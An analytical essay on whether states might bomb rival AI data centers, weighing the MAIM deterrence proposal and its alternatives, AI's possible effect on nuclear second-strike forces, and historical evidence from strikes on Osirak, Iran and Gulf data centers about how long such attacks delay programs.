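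Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many discoveries needing years of testing or manufacturing before they bring an advantage. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate harms, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, and that bombing another country's data centers would do little about them.

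His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and on misuse and loss of control. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society and its AI industry harder to damage by dispersing and protecting data centers, keeping backup capacity, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing to operate through disruption. He also wants to preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

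Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't remove the fear of attack, because the two countries trust each other too little. He also accepts that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might act rashly, even if he is right that none is coming. In early 2026 he saw little sign of such thinking in either capital. But the case for a gradual transition is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues think AI is arguably in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

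Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April. Strategists at the time used "ride out" to mean absorbing an attack before responding. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whichever course the technology took. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

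These measures change the calculation for both countries. If China's chance of successfully attacking American AI projects (s) falls from 60 to 20 percent, its strike gains only 3 instead of 9. If the United States can counter Chinese weapons well enough to cut its loss from a Chinese lead (L) from 100 to 60, an American strike with the original odds gains 5.4, so Washington is less tempted to attack. The United States could take most of these steps without China's agreement, which is a considerable advantage over a treaty.

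Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version of resilience, in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Mazarr's plan has some of the same difficulty because he would also hide parts of the American AI system. If China did the same, Washington would find it harder to get the intelligence he wants.

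The sharpest disagreement with MAIM is over protecting data centers. RAND's study of preventive attack also recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, because a government has less reason to attack if destroying a few buildings won't stop the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would make panic more likely.

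Which side has the stronger case depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. If China and the United States have similar capabilities and both disperse their data centers, each loses an opportunity to cripple the other without giving its rival a path to dominance. If one is far ahead and fortifies the site where it expects to build superintelligence, its rival may conclude that it must attack before the work is finished. Mazarr tries to avoid this by asking the United States to keep up in AI, but he doesn't explain how to reassure China if the United States pulls far ahead.

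## The case that attacks on AI compute could disarm

MAIM's critics generally treat a data center as a place where engineers build a future capability, so they class an attack on it as prevention. They could be wrong if a country's data centers also run the forces it would use to retaliate, because destroying them would at least partly disarm the country. Their description could also be incomplete if the AI a rival is training might soon be able to destroy the attacker's nuclear forces, because the attacker would then be striking to avoid being disarmed itself.

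### Compute as a retaliatory force

One could argue that compute is itself a retaliatory force. Suppose a country comes to rely on AI for much of its military power. Its models pick out targets in satellite images, guide swarms of drones and run thousands of cyber operations at once. An enemy that destroyed the data centers would leave the drones without guidance and stop the cyber operations. Wohlstetter judged bombers by whether they could survive an attack, and these forces would fail that test and so deter little. Each side would then have a reason to strike first.

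Karl Mueller makes a related but weaker point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection. He notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its military or economic power, even if fears about AI had nothing to do with the war. But weakening an enemy is much less than removing its ability to retaliate.

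Suppose an attacker destroyed every large AI training center in the United States or China. The table shows the main nuclear forces each country would still have. The American estimates come mostly from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The Chinese estimates come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and its accompanying table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

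| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile submarines** | 14, with about 1,895 warheads for their missiles | 6, with about 72 warheads |
| **Long-range land-based missiles** | 400 missiles, with about 800 warheads | 475 launchers, with about 409 warheads |
| **Nuclear bombers** | About 65, with about 805 warheads | About 20, with about 20 warheads |
| **Total usable warheads** | About 3,700 | About 620 |

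The totals include some shorter-range weapons, and many of China's new silos may still be empty.

These forces differ in how well they would survive a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that two of the 14 American submarines are in overhaul and counts about 1,000 warheads on the other 12, or a little over 80 each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says eight of the 14 operate from one base in Washington State. An attacker might catch some submarines in port, but those on patrol would be very hard to find.

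China's nuclear forces are more exposed than America's. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, although Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have loaded about 34. Its submarines are noisy, and satellite images from March 8, 2026, showed all six at a naval base or a shipyard. A surprise nuclear attack on these forces might do much more damage to China's ability to retaliate than to America's. But a strike on data centers alone would leave China's warheads, launchers and submarines intact.

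Both countries would also keep most of their conventional forces. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach American bases on Guam. Kristensen and colleagues think most of these launchers probably have conventional missions.

Nuclear forces use some AI, but governments keep the details secret. Kristensen and Korda report a common assumption that it mainly helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that nuclear forces have also used automation for decades, but mostly software that follows if-then rules written by people. Such software doesn't need a large data center. A navy that lost its AI services might find it harder to schedule repairs, but its submarines could still fire.

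The C1/C2 threshold shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival struck first. If the government struck first instead, the rival's nuclear retaliation would do 85 units of harm, and AI-run drones and cyberattacks would add 5. Destroying the rival's compute in the first strike would prevent those 5, so striking first would make sense at an 85 percent chance of attack instead of 90, which gives the government little reason to rush.

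Now suppose the rival has no nuclear weapons and depends on AI for most of its retaliation. If this rival struck first, it would cause 50 units of harm. Its retaliation would cause 40 if its data centers survived and 10 if they didn't. Destroying them lowers the threshold for striking first from an 80 percent chance of being attacked to 20 percent, which gives an attacker as strong a reason to target compute as to target exposed missiles.

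### What would have to change

Attacks on AI compute could disarm a country only if its retaliation depended mainly on AI, that AI ran at a few sites an enemy could destroy, and the country had no adequate substitute.

Attacks on computing centers can disarm a rival only if its ability to retaliate depends on a few sites that can be destroyed. This is a serious obstacle, because a country would retaliate with models it has already trained, and copies of those can run in many buildings. Smaller models can run on chips aboard drones. If a country needed a million copies for a cyber campaign, it might have enough chips for only 100,000 after losing its largest sites. It would still retaliate, but more weakly.

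The other two conditions could come closer to being true if governments automate more of their nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation will look. Such a country might use automation to detect an attack sooner or to get launch orders through damaged communications.

Such dependence could matter most in early warning. The US Defense Department believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles, if attacked, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. Kristensen and Korda, citing the department's 2025 report, write that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars can probably confirm the launch.

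If a country sorted such warnings with AI models running at only two or three data centers, an enemy could begin a disarming first strike by destroying those centers, blinding the country before attacking its silos. A careful government would spread the work over several protected command posts and keep some missiles that could survive an attack without warning. But the United States left many of its bombers exposed on runways in the 1950s, so such carelessness is possible.

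Nuclear rivals might also fight a war in which both tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. If AI did most of the fighting, a state that destroyed its enemy's compute might leave it nearly helpless in such a war. In his 2025 essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, James Fearon explains why this advantage would be incomplete. He compares wars between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side without compute would be losing the conventional war, but it could still put pressure on its enemy by raising the risk of a nuclear one.

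### Compute as the source of a disarming strike

A government might instead attack a rival's compute because it expects the rival's AI to produce the means of disarming it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might find submarines or block retaliation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the RAND collection that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

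In November 2025 the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who described three ways a state could undermine a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop any missiles that were left. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, but they set out the case for worrying about each.

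**Finding the weapons.** Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous, radar barely penetrates seawater, and the submarines make very little noise against a loud background. An AI might combine signals from thousands of sensors that are too faint for human analysts to notice, while underwater drones patrolled continuously and relayed what they heard. Mobile launchers look easier to find. Crews hide them under bridges and in tunnels and move them at night or under cloud, but governments already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and a model could search the rest. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a government could train the model on pictures of them.

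Horowitz and colleagues noted this possibility in 2019 but cautioned that a disarming strike requires knowing where the weapons are when the warheads arrive. If a model locates a mobile launcher an hour late, the launcher will have moved and the strike will miss it.

An AI that was very good at finding flaws in software might break into the networks that carry a leader's orders to missile crews. The leader could then be unable to reach the crews, even while safe in a bunker hundreds of meters underground.

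An AI might also design better missile interceptors or coordinate them better. Even a modest defense might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

A breakthrough in finding submarines would worry the United States more than China, because the United States assigns about half of its usable warheads to submarine missiles and China assigns only about 12 percent. China would worry more about a breakthrough in finding mobile launchers, since it assigns about 30 percent of its usable warheads to long-range missiles on such launchers and the United States has no missiles of this kind.

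### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks AI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, even if it becomes superintelligent. He complains that people discussing superintelligence often assume it can do anything physics allows, which leaves policymakers with nothing to discuss. So he looks for things it couldn't do. It couldn't know which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't precisely predict events that depend on a vast number of interactions nobody can observe.

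A splendid first strike is an event of that kind. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work correctly at nearly the same time, and nobody could test the plan on the real target. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that combining the sensor data may be beyond any computer and that defenders can make the problem harder with decoys.

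Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose ten American submarines are at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60 percent of the time. China has about 132 mobile launchers for its long-range missiles, and even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, an attacker would miss at least one about 73 percent of the time.

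The chances may not be independent, since one new sensor might expose every submarine, or one good decoy might fool the whole system. The attacker would have to guess which without a test, and could lose several cities if it guessed wrong. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one survivor would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

The target country would also respond. Fearon lists countermeasures against each of the three threats:

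- Against a search for its weapons, it could use decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide nuclear weapons in the oceans or in distant orbits. If the seas became transparent, it could even put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters couldn't go.
- Against cyberattacks on its command network, it could disconnect the network from outside systems more thoroughly and use codes printed on paper. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the network only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
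- Against missile defenses, it could send more decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid missiles altogether and smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's territory. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Several of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani and Winter-Levy make the same point about launchers, which a country can protect with netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster trucks.

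Fearon allows one exception. AI that could control people's minds might get around every safeguard that depends on humans, if one side could use it first. He considers this fanciful and adds that nuclear weapons would then be far from the only problem.

He limits his argument to arsenals that governments have prepared to survive an attack, and for those it is persuasive. China's arsenal doesn't yet fit that description very well. An attacker that destroyed China's warheads in storage wouldn't need to find every launcher, since a launcher without a warhead can't retaliate. China can correct this by loading more warheads and spreading them out, and its forces already practice raising their readiness. But doing this permanently would raise the risk of accidents and unauthorized launches in order to guard against a threat that might never appear.

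Fearon acknowledges drawbacks like these. He expects states to build more weapons and adopt riskier postures if AI weakens their present forces. He doubts that any leader would plan a first strike in peacetime, but he thinks better first-strike capability could be dangerous in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other will go first. A smuggled bomb would be an especially alarming way to restore deterrence, because its owner might lose control of it.

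### Prevention, even when the fear is of being disarmed

Suppose a government rejects Fearon's reassurance and bombs a laboratory whose AI might one day find the government's submarines. The government fears a disarming strike, but its own attack is a preventive denial strike rather than a disarming one, because its rival still has every missile it had before the bombing.

A strike on AI compute differs from most preventive strikes because the attacker is trying to protect its own second-strike capability, without which it could lose everything else. That raises L, the loss it expects if the rival succeeds, and so makes a strike more attractive, but the attacker is still acting on a forecast.

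The forecast could prompt an attack even if it is wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, and finds it unclear whether AI will ever allow that. A government that feared for its country's survival might attack anyway. Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close the technology is. Faced with the same data center, a government that believes Fearon has much less reason to attack than one that believes Hendrycks.

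### If the ability could arrive within days

Some of Fearon's countermeasures take much longer than others. An army can cover roads with netting in days, but a navy needs years to build a quieter submarine. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether one state can turn AI into a military advantage faster than others can adapt. If it can, the others may face a "window of vulnerability" in which their deterrents are temporarily unsafe.

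Better analysis of intelligence could produce such a window very quickly. Rivals could see a state covering the ocean floor with sensors or building a national missile defense. But if the state applied a better model to satellite images it had already collected, its rivals might never know that their launchers had become easier to find.

Suppose a government learns that its rival's AI may be able to locate all of the government's nuclear forces by the end of the week. Would bombing the data center tonight be a preventive strike or a preemptive one?

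Whether bombing the computing centers is preemptive or preventive depends on whether the rival is about to attack. Having an AI that can find submarines doesn't mean the rival has decided to destroy them. If it hasn't decided to and shows no sign of doing so, the bombing is preventive, however little time remains, just as Israel's urgent raid on Osirak was.

A rival's ability to attack is not enough to make a strike against it preemptive. If it were, almost any strike between nuclear powers would qualify. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States could therefore attack each other within minutes at any time, but nobody concludes that an American strike on Russia would be preemptive just because Russian missiles were ready to launch.

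States have also passed up chances to use a great nuclear advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and didn't attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says its leaders didn't want to start another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack.

Bombing the data center would be preemptive if the rival had also put its forces on alert, chosen a date and was waiting only for the AI to supply the targets. The government would then have good reason to expect an attack within days, and the AI would be part of that attack, much like the radar that guides a missile. The bombing still wouldn't disarm the rival, since its missiles would survive.

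An example with invented numbers shows how the two motives differ. Suppose the government sees a 90 percent chance that the AI will have the ability within a week, but only a 2 percent chance that the rival would then attack. An attack would do 100 units of harm. Bombing the data center would certainly stop the AI, but the retaliation would do 20 units of harm. The expected harm from an attack is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.8, which is far less than 20, so the fear of attack doesn't justify the bombing. If the rival puts its forces on alert and the 2 percent chance rises to 50 percent, the expected harm is 45, and preemption becomes the less harmful choice.

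Now suppose the forces stay off alert, but the government sees a 50 percent chance that the rival would use its new ability to dictate terms, which would be a loss of 60. The expected loss from that is 0.9 × 0.5 × 60, or 27. The government might well bomb the data center, but its motive would be preventive, even with only a week left, because it would be trying to avoid a peace it couldn't accept.

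A government that waited for proof of an impending attack could wait too long, because a rival planning a surprise attack would hide its preparations and, with thousands of warheads already on alert, might have few to make. This is a good reason to accept strong evidence short of proof, as RAND's broader definition of preemption does. But the evidence still has to be about an attack. A government that learns only that its rival's AI is improving has learned about the rival's capabilities, but has no new evidence that the rival has decided to attack.

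Turning the AI's success into an attack would also take more work than "days" implies. According to Winter-Levy, armed forces would have to test the new system, change their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, all without alarming the other side. A president told that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon might not believe it. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Rivals with a model that only searches existing images could move faster, but their leaders would still have to risk hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on an untested result.

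The threatened government could instead send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers, put out decoys and jam the sensors that supply the AI with data. Its rival might read some of these moves as preparations for war. But they would make the government's forces harder to destroy whether or not an attack was coming, and they wouldn't start a war if the intelligence about the AI turned out to be wrong.

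## How long an attack delays a program

A government that bombs a rival's project delays it, but has to guess for how long. Under the rule for denial strikes, even an attack that is certain to work is worth little if the rival soon recovers. Nobody is known to have bombed a data center to stop a rival from training an AI, so most of the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs.

The delay from an attack is the gap between the date when the rival gets the weapon and the date when it would have got it without the attack. Nobody can observe the second date, so delay is harder to establish than damage. Officials usually talk about the damage because satellites can photograph it. An attack may also make the rival want the weapon more. Suppose a program has six years of work left and an attack adds three more. At the old pace it would finish in nine years. If the government responds by doubling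 the pace, the program finishes in four and a half years, a year and a half sooner than it would have without the attack.

### The record of attacks on nuclear sites

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They count an attack if a government used force against facilities tied to a weapons program to delay the bomb. The dataset includes both wartime attacks, such as the Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, and peacetime attacks, such as the one on Osirak.

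Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation did much to deter attackers. Governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to stop a state they feared. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict (2.845, standard error 1.006). This confirms the calculation, but not whether the dataset includes every attack that a cabinet discussed in secret and then dropped.

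The finding about retaliation may not apply to AI projects in China or the United States, because the targets in the dataset had no nuclear weapons.

The dataset also explains when governments attack, not how much time they gain. On time gained, the policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record doesn't support claims that air strikes always produce the desired results. Attacks may temporarily halt a program, but they can also push it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

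Two cases show how hard it is to tell how much an attack contributed to a program's failure. In 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment that made heavy water for Germany at the Norsk Hydro plant, but the plant was producing again within months. Germany never built a bomb, but it was nowhere near one anyway. Syria is stronger evidence that bombing can work, since there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. But Syria had depended on foreign help to build the reactor, and civil war broke out four years after the strike, which may also help explain why it didn't rebuild.

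### Osirak

The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had about as good a physical result as an attacker could hope for. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating, and Iraq never replaced it.

How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. It was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had tried to make plutonium illegally, it would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel. So the raid may have destroyed a reactor that wouldn't have led to a bomb anyway.

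Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons program where none had existed and forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed after the strike to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the complex where the reactor had stood, and by 1987 Iraq had begun working to turn nuclear material into a bomb. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of outcome the "preventive war paradox", in which a successful military operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

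Israel's defenders can fairly point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, but those ten years can't all count as time gained if Iraq had no weapons program in 1981 for the raid to delay. The raid also wasn't the only cause of the program that followed, because Iraq had other reasons to want a bomb, including its long war with Iran. Iraq's increased determination to build a bomb is better documented than the delay. The 1991 Gulf War, and the inspections Iraq had to accept after losing it, finally stopped the program.

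### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010, roughly a tenth of those it had installed. Obama administration officials estimated that the Stuxnet worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Both sides could be partly right, because Iran might have expanded even faster without the worm. But a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with output that never fell for long.

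There is little evidence that Stuxnet changed Iran's goals. Iran kept enriching uranium, and around the start of 2012 it began doing so at Fordow, a site inside a mountain. The worm also brought the attackers far less retaliation and condemnation than an air raid would have, so even a short delay may have been worth it to them. A country with spare centrifuges can replace a thousand without much delay, and a country with spare chips might be able to do the same.

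### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and the United States joined by bombing Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks caused severe damage. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged facility since the first strikes, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*.

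American officials disagreed from the start about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in early July that it was one to two years. Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged* relays a Reuters report from May 2026 that American agencies had thought Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterward. Those figures imply a delay of about six months, which is between the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate and the Pentagon's.

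Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Even if that is true of the plants, Iran could still be within a year of a bomb, because it already had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60. The IAEA believes that about half of this stockpile was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check.

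The six months also don't translate into a calendar date, because American agencies were estimating how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb. By their estimate, Iran could have had one by the summer of 2026 if it had decided immediately in June 2025, but the strikes delay nothing if it never decides to build one.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, partly to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. According to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), the attacks concentrated on conventional military targets, and after two months the estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb hadn't changed. If Iran's account is right, later American strikes hit at least one more nuclear site, the unfinished Darkhovin power plant, in July. By mid-November the fighting had dropped to occasional exchanges. Secretary of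 State Marco Rubio said there was no more need for military action, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, but American aircraft hit an Iranian missile site days later.

Meanwhile more Iranians in power have come to want a bomb. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* opens with a remark from October 2025 by Ali Shamkhani, a former defense minister, who said he would support building one if he could return to the 1990s. The 2026 war pushed opinion much further. Its opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Antena 3's *Paradoxul războiului din Iran*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes an insider who thinks support for a bomb within the regime has since risen from almost zero to more than 50 percent.

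Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports an American assessment in July that Khamenei's son and successor wants a warhead for a long-range missile. Iran denies it. Sharifi, in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, also found Iranians who argue that trying to build a bomb would bring new strikes before the attempt could succeed. The threat of another attack may therefore be restraining Iran, even as the memory of the last ones makes a bomb more attractive. The effect of losing nuclear sites is hard to separate from that of losing a leader and dozens of senior officials.

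The attacks have also left Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor and better protected against another strike. The IAEA lost access to the bombed sites in June 2025, and its inspectors' only visit since then was to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. Iran has told the agency that inspections can't resume while the United States is threatening the country. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. American and Israeli officials say that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to a deep site known as Pickaxe Mountain.

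### The attack on China that didn't happen

The encyclopedia article *Military attacks on nuclear facilities* notes that the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear program. The Johnson administration considered it again in 1964. A State Department study that spring estimated that even a successful attack would put the known facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later.

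A delay of four or five years is far longer than the strikes on Iran seem to have caused, but Johnson's advisers still thought an attack wasn't worth the risk. They didn't expect a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very much. The delay may also have been shorter than they estimated. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack based on what they knew might have missed the uranium production.

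Nobody can say whether an attack would have made China more determined to build the bomb, but the effect might have been small because its leaders were already giving the bomb very high priority. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic test, but it didn't use its new weapons to drive the United States out of Asia, as some Americans had feared it would. This is only one case, and a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have far more at stake than President Johnson did.

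### The data centers hit in 2026

Iran attacked American data centers in the Persian Gulf in the first days of the 2026 war. Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed the damage. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings, cut off power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports damage to a second site in Bahrain in April.

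The recovery has been slow. More than six months later, Amazon had restored only five services in Abu Dhabi and five in Bahrain, while well over 100 remained disrupted at each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. In September, Amazon told customers that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centers). It was replacing equipment in the UAE and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

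Amazon designs its services so that other data centers can take over when one fails. But the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain reached more than one zone, which was more than the system could withstand. Customers with copies farther away did much better. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports Amazon's statement that most customers had restored their services from copies elsewhere.

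Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave more than one reason for the attacks. In March they said they had struck Bahrain to determine what role the data centers played in supporting American military and intelligence operations, according to Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*. In July they claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in retaliation for the strikes on Darkhovin. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* notes that nobody had independently verified the July claim.

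Iran's attacks fit neither argument for striking first. The war had already begun. Iran wasn't trying to destroy forces that would otherwise retaliate, and the United States went on bombing. Iran also didn't say it wanted to delay an American AI, and it hit ordinary cloud-computing centers rather than sites for training advanced models. If its claims about military use were true, the attacks were an attempt to weaken an enemy during a war. The accompanying threats look more like deterrence by punishment. The Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

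The attacks may still slow AI development in the Gulf. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE but hadn't signed a lease by September, The Wall Street Journal reported. But EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had continued without broad stoppages. Like Iran, the UAE has responded to bombing by looking for ways to make the next attack harder, and has considered spreading the complex around the country and putting data centers underground.

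### From a wrecked building to a delayed AI

Amazon's repairs do not show that bombing an AI data center would set its owner back by six months or more. Amazon has been working in a war zone, with little reason to put expensive equipment back where another drone might hit it, and it could serve its customers from other regions. A government that thought its survival depended on an AI project would hurry more.

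A large data center often takes two or three years from planning to operation, but a determined company can move much faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Whoever rebuilds after an attack might also start with the land, the permits and perhaps a working power connection.

The chips are a bigger problem. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI data center at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity, largely because of the chips. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so replacing a lost gigawatt would cost it about three months of that spending. But chipmakers can't produce several hundred thousand extra chips on request, so the replacements would mostly come from orders meant for other sites.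 The United States could arrange that more easily than China, because American export controls limit China's access to the best chips. The same physical damage could therefore delay China for longer.

An attack can delay a program by less time than it takes to rebuild. Suppose a country loses a fifth of the compute it uses for AI development and replaces it all after a year. It loses 0.2 × 12, or 2.4, months of work. If it moves chips from chatbots and other commercial services to its most important project, that project may lose only a few weeks. But if the destroyed site was the only one able to handle the largest training run, and the developer couldn't divide the run among smaller sites, the run might have to wait for most of the year.

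Even a very destructive attack would spare any weights, training code and saved training runs that the developer had copied to other sites. It would also leave the engineers' knowledge, the data centers the attacker didn't hit and the factories that make new chips. Like Iran's enriched uranium, the copied weights preserve work a program has already done. They are easier to save from an attack because a developer can make as many copies as it likes, while Iran has to hide a single stockpile. But each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the weights. The Bahrain customers who lost everything show that copies don't help if they are all in the same place, though a developer with a model worth billions of dollars has a strong reason to spread them out.

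### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months would have made little difference to a nuclear program that needed ten years, but it could matter a great deal in AI because the technology may change so much in that time. If the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival that stands still for a year misses three doublings. If the two sides started level, the attacker's AI can then handle tasks eight times as long. The table also shows the gap for slower rates.

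| Time for capability to double | Gap after a 6-month delay | Gap after a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| **4 months** | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| **12 months** | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| **24 months** | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A state that is behind could take the lead by briefly delaying its rival. If it trails by six months and stops its rival for twelve, it ends up six months ahead. But it would have to stop progress across the rival's whole country. The United States has several leading developers with separate data centers, so destroying one developer's site might only put another American company in the lead.

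The gaps in the table are also probably too large. A rival's researchers can usually keep improving their methods with whatever chips they have left. Its replacement chips will probably be better than the old ones, and it can copy methods that others published in the meantime. It might make up a year's progress in a few months. Task length also doesn't measure military power, so an AI that handles tasks eight times as long doesn't make a country eight times as strong.

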